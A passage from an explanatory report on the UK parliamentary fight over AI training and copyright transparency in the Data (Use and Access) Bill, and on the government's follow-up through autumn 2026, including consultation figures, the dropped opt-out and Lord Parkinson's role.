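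MPs from several parties suggested a compromise, pointing to the Digital Economy Act 2010, which they said had given ministers a reserve power to act if music piracy got out of hand. Bryant then read the debates on the Act and reported on 10 June that it had followed a white paper and that later ministers had never implemented most of it. That makes the Act a weaker model of success, but it was still a precedent for taking a power before deciding how to use it.

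### Whether the Lords had to give way

At the end of his first speech, Parkinson accepted the convention that the Lords respects the will of the elected House, but said it "relies on the Government engaging faithfully" on substance. He denied that continued disagreement would be a constitutional crisis. He pointed out that the government was removing almost 90 peers, nearly all from outside its own benches, and said it should show the House more respect if it wanted peers to keep to the conventions.

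Former ministers on both sides backed the main point. Lord Rooker, a Labour peer, said he had found ping-pong infuriating in office but had never sent a bill back with nothing to offer. Parkinson's version would let peers judge whether ministers had acted in good faith, so they could release themselves from the convention whenever they were annoyed enough. His point about the 90 members makes this problem worse, because their removal had nothing to do with copyright. Bryant answered that the governing party had barely a fifth of the seats in the Lords, which made restraint there all the more important.

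By 4 June the government had turned Jones's promises into amendments, and that day she asked peers to accept them and drop 49F. Kidron asked the House to insist on 49F instead. Jones warned that peers were choosing whether they wanted "the entire Bill to fall", along with its help for bereaved parents, its offences on intimate deepfakes and £10 billion of economic growth.

In his short second speech, Parkinson said that Conservative MPs, including his colleagues in the shadow culture team, had "voted proudly" for 49F the day before. He said that long rounds of ping-pong had happened before, and that the government had brought this one on itself by wasting two opportunities on financial privilege. He argued that Kidron was right to insist because "the protection of private property and the dignity of labour" were at stake, and denied that this was the point that would kill the Bill.

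The two principles came from different parties. Forsyth had argued on 2 June that a Conservative must defend private property, and Brennan, a Labour peer, had spoken of the dignity of labour earlier that afternoon. These principles can conflict. Brennan feared that the big record labels would license their catalogues to AI companies without including the musicians in the talks. A transparency duty owed to copyright owners would help the labels negotiate, but the musicians might receive little of the money. Swift had spent years in that position, because another company owned the recordings she had made.

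Parkinson and Kidron were right about the procedure. The Lords had so far answered each rejection with a new amendment, so this would be the first time it had insisted on one. Kidron explained that the Commons would then have three choices: accept 49F, offer an alternative, or insist on its own position and offer nothing. Only the last would produce double insistence and end the Bill, and the government had the majority to decide which to take. She had checked this with the parliamentary officials who advise on bills, and she promised not to press the matter again whatever MPs did. When a Liberal Democrat asked Jones to confirm that a vote for Kidron would not itself end the Bill, she replied by citing the primacy of the Commons. Baroness O'Loan, a crossbencher, then asked her about the same point, and Jones said there was "a danger that the Bill will collapse".

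Jones had a point, since a vote to insist would take the Bill one step closer to falling, and peers had to trust ministers not to take the next step.

Russell tried to calm the House with figures from its library. Since 1997, he said, 14 bills that began in the Lords had gone through three or more rounds: 11 had three, one had four and two had five. This supported Parkinson's remark that a long dispute was not unprecedented. The figures do not cover how often peers had insisted so late, or over something a bill left out. Bryant had made the latter point on 3 June, when he said that earlier long disputes were about what governments had put into their bills.

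Kidron lost some supporters because of these arguments. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer, voted with the government on this issue for the first time, though he said it had handled the matter "appallingly". Brennan could not bring himself to vote against the elected House for an amendment he thought inadequate. Camrose called the government's conduct "reprehensible" and urged ministers to work with Kidron if they lost, but repeated that a responsible Opposition would ultimately respect the Commons. Peers voted to insist by 221 to 116, according to UK Parliament. The debate is on Parallel Parliament.

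Parkinson's argument that afternoon was therefore closer to that of Conservative MPs than to Camrose's. The party could support 49F in the Commons and hold back in the Lords without contradicting itself, because MPs could vote for it without defying an elected House. Parkinson told peers to persist, which his front bench was unwilling to do.

### The settlement of 11 June

The government took the second of Kidron's three choices. On 10 June MPs again rejected 49F, by 303 votes to 189 according to TheyWorkForYou, and offered in its place the amendments that Jones had put before the Lords six days earlier. This alternative meant there was no double insistence.

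Bryant also promised a cross-party group of MPs and peers to advise on policy, alongside working groups of creative and AI companies. Dame Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative who chaired the Commons culture committee, called it "a distraction technique". She said that AI companies had walked away from the last government's working group and that she saw no reason to expect a different result. Bryant replied that her committee had requested some of the amendments. He had earlier said they almost exactly matched proposals the Conservatives had made in the Commons. Westminster Brief reported the exchange.

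The Bill returned to the Lords the next evening. As promised, Kidron did not press her case to a vote, though she accused the government of letting "billionaires" bully it. Berkeley then proposed a new amendment, 49U, which would have added a disclosure rule to copyright law. Developers serving the UK would have had to publish a list of the copyright works they had trained on, except any they had licensed, and say how they had obtained them. Berkeley expected this to encourage licensing, since a developer that paid for a work could keep its use private. He relied on copyright owners to enforce the rule in court, avoiding the cost of a regulator. But the amendment contained no penalty of its own, and it would have required developers who had infringed copyright to publish the evidence against themselves.

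Forsyth asked why ministers would not at least take a power they could use later. Jones said their existing powers were sufficient, without naming any. Her answer is hard to reconcile with Bryant's repeated statements that the government would need to legislate. Jones also warned that another defeat would bring another government amendment with the same substance.

Camrose blamed ministers for the deadlock but again said that the Opposition wanted to avoid a long disagreement. Parkinson did not speak. Berkeley then withdrew his amendment, saying "enough probably is enough", and peers accepted the government's terms without a vote, according to Parallel Parliament.

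Under those terms, the government had nine months from the Act's passing to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. The report had to contain proposals on technical standards, access to data, transparency, licensing and, now, enforcement, including by a regulator. On each subject, it had to cover AI systems developed outside the UK. The technology secretary had to make a progress statement within six months unless both documents had already been published. The Act set no date for legislation and did not require AI developers to disclose anything to copyright owners.

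## After the Act: what the government did on opt-out and transparency

The Data (Use and Access) Bill became law on 19 June 2025 (Wilkins, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, 2026). Parkinson had complained that ministers were not listening to creative businesses and were too slow to act on disclosure. In the nine months after the Act passed, the government consulted much more widely and gave up its preference for an opt-out. By the autumn of 2026, it had still not decided whether to adopt a transparency duty.

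### How the consultation respondents divided

The Act required a progress statement within six months, and the UK Government published it on 15 December 2025, three days before the deadline. By then the technology and culture secretaries had held three round tables with creative businesses, media companies, AI developers and academics. They had also convened the cross-party group that Bryant promised in June, which met MPs in October and peers in November. Four expert groups, on technical standards, transparency, licensing and wider support for creatives, met between 24 November and 4 December.

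This partly addressed Parkinson's complaint of February 2025, since the technology secretary was now meeting both sectors. But the experts did not discuss how disclosure might work until more than five months after the Act.

About 80 officials read the 11,500 consultation responses themselves, because the government had promised not to use AI for the job. The December figures covered only the 10,112 responses that came through the online form. For the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials also tried to record the preferences of people who had replied by email, which changed the percentages.

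| Option | December 2025 (online only) | March 2026 (online and email) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: do nothing | 7% | 10% |
| 1: always require a licence | 88% | 81% |
| 2: broad exception | 0.5% | Lowest of the four |
| 3: exception with an opt-out | 3% | 3% |

Many supporters of Option 1 were content with copyright law as it stood, although the option sounds like a demand for stricter law. They wanted help enforcing the existing law, above all through disclosure by developers. That is close to what Kidron had proposed and Parkinson had supported.

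Most responses to the consultation came from the creative industries, and more than 3,000 followed templates that organisations or individuals had circulated, so the results do not measure public opinion as a poll would. Most technology respondents preferred one of the two exceptions. Still, the figures support Kidron's claim in June 2025 that most respondents would welcome a transparency duty. Over 90% agreed that developers should disclose the sources of their training material, although the question was broad enough that technology companies could agree too.

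### Why ministers gave up the opt-out

The government published its report and impact assessment on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as technology secretary, said in a written statement that the government "no longer has a preferred option" (UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026)).

Few people on either side had wanted the opt-out. Creative groups responding to the 2024 proposal objected to both the principle and the work involved. UK Music, a trade body, argued that consent "must be obtained, never assumed", and the Creators' Rights Alliance thought that opting out large volumes of work would be impossible. Several developers of large models expected that if opting out became easy, so many copyright owners would do it that the exception would be of little use. OpenAI objected that it would have to check for new opt-outs before each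 training run, remove works and retrain. But Google supported a modified version, and techUK, which represents technology companies, said some of its members saw the opt-out as the minimum needed to compete with the EU.

These critics predicted opposite outcomes, and the government could not tell which would happen. If owners found it hard to reserve their rights, developers could take most of what is openly available online, much as under the broad exception the Conservatives had proposed in 2022. But if owners found it easy, developers would still need licences for so much material that little would change. The government could not say whether a new exception would bring training to Britain either, since that also depends on energy costs and computing facilities.

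The UK Government's impact assessment put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option, saying that the evidence was changing too quickly. The government also knew of no company training a frontier model, the most capable kind, in a British data centre. The economic case for the opt-out had therefore depended partly on attracting an activity that barely existed in Britain, with no reliable estimate of how much would come. The assessment settled little, even though MPs had rejected Amendment 49F partly because an assessment was on its way.

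Oliver Fairhurst, writing on a specialist legal blog, concluded that the government had "essentially binned all of its options" (Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*). That is fair as far as changes to the law go, but leaving the law unchanged was one of the four options, and it remains in force, so the photographer can still refuse to let AI developers train on her work without having to reserve her rights.

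The government is, however, considering a narrower exception for scientific research, or for public-interest uses such as finding harmful content online. One version would exclude models that produce competing work, so a company could not rely on it to copy songs for a music generator.

Ministers also decided against extending copyright law to models trained abroad, which Kidron's January package would have done. They feared that some developers would delay their products in Britain or withdraw them, which would hurt the smaller British companies that build on foreign models. They left the question to the courts. In the Getty case, the High Court had accepted that a model trained abroad could count as an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy of the work, and there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion did. A photographer's right to refuse is therefore strongest against companies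 that copy work in Britain, which are rarely the ones that build the largest models.

### Best practice instead of a duty

The government accepted much of Parkinson's argument on disclosure. In its impact assessment, it treated the fact that copyright owners did not know who had used their work as a market failure, and cited a survey by an artists' rights organisation in which 22% said AI developers had trained on their work and 63% were unsure. In the main report, it agreed that greater transparency would help owners assert their rights, but proposed only to develop "best practice" with industry and other experts, which might inform later legislation.

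The main difficulty with transparency was how much detail to require. The News Media Association wanted file names, digital identifiers and the name of the publisher from which a developer had taken each item. Developers replied that a single item may contain several works with different owners, that no reliable register exists for identifying them, and that they do not use everything they collect. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, warned that disclosing individual works would require manual checking and that new entrants would leave the market. But Hugging Face, a platform that hosts datasets and models, said that good documentation was not a great burden with the right tools, and that the best-documented datasets on its site were also the most downloaded.

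Some respondents suggested a compromise. Developers would publish a list of the databases they had used, and a copyright owner who suspected a breach could ask about particular works, much as people can ask a company what personal data it holds on them. This deals with the worry about trade secrets better than Kidron's first package did, because competitors would not see a full list of works. It does not solve the practical problem, since a company can answer an author's request only if it can find her book in its files.

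Other governments have already decided how much detail developers must disclose. Since August 2025 the EU has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary that identifies the main public datasets and the crawlers they used, but need not list every work. California has required a high-level summary of datasets since January 2026. The British government wants to see how these rules work before deciding on its own rules. Waiting has some merit, because British copyright owners can read the foreign summaries too. But an author who learns that a developer used a huge web crawl still does not know whether it included her book.

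Voluntary measures also have a poor record on this subject. The previous government's code of practice came to nothing, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to follow a new one. But large developers that sell in the EU now have to compile some of this information anyway, so publishing it in Britain would take them less work.

Kendall made the work on disclosure part of a wider review of how creators can control their work online, which would also cover technical standards. The review would look for gaps and consider whether the government had a role in filling them. She gave no publication date. Amendment 49F would have required her to publish a draft transparency bill by about mid-June 2026.

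She defended this pace by citing the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had reported on AI, copyright and the creative industries earlier in March. She said the committee had recognised that "it will take time to get this right". In its own report, the government left the committee's findings to be considered later.

Kendall also rejected "any suggestion that we must choose" between the creative industries and AI. Parkinson had made nearly the same point in June 2025, when he accused ministers of presenting a binary choice. The two sectors are hard to separate in official statistics. According to the UK Government, the creative industries added £146 billion to the economy in 2024, but £62 billion of that came from IT, software and computer services, a category that includes much of the AI sector. The remaining £84 billion would be a fairer figure for the comparison with other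 industries that Parkinson made in May 2025.

### New departments and unfinished work

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and scrapped DSIT on his first day, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026). According to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, and the business department added "Innovation" and "Science" to its name. The culture department took over telecoms and online safety and regained "Digital" in its name.

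The announcement did not mention copyright. Government Technology reported in *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* that Kanishka Narayan had become AI minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Three departments therefore now had some claim to the subject.

In August, Baroness Keeley, a Labour peer, appealed to Burnham's new government to protect musicians from AI (Keeley (2026), in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*). Edward Phelan had started a petition in April to require AI developers by law to disclose the copyright works they train on, in enough detail for creators to identify their own (Phelan, in *Protect creators' rights*). By 12 August it had passed the 10,000 signatures needed for an official reply.

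The business department answered on 27 August that the review announced in March would inform whether the government had a role. It did not reject a statutory duty. Officials were considering what information creators would find useful and what developers "could reasonably provide", but the reply gave no date for finishing this work. The government had put much the same questions to the public in December 2024, and its expert group had discussed them a year later.

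The department's name at the foot of that reply suggests that it had taken over copyright policy. But on 13 October Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries in the culture department, that it "remains unclear" who had the lead (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)). She acknowledged that many creative people had been relieved when the government stopped preferring an opt-out, but said the government had yet to set out any regulatory action while the technology was moving quickly. Her six questions also covered Kendall's programme, much of which was late or had no deadline.

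| Promised in March 2026 | Due | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on digital replicas, which are AI copies of a person's voice or face | Summer 2026 | Not launched by 13 October |
| Taskforce on labelling AI-generated content | Interim report in autumn 2026 | Dinenage asked what progress it had made |
| Review of creators' control, including best practice on disclosure | No date | Not published by 13 October |
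| Working group on independent and smaller creative organisations | No date | Government still setting it up on 27 August |

Dinenage asked Murray to respond by 30 October. News coverage up to early December does not appear to mention a reply.

His answer could affect which Conservative speaks on the subject in the Lords. Parkinson shadows the culture department, so if the business department leads, a colleague would probably handle any future bill on AI and copyright, as Camrose did in 2025. Parkinson is not known to have spoken or asked a question on the subject after 4 June 2025, and an archive of his contributions up to July 2026 lists no later session devoted to it.
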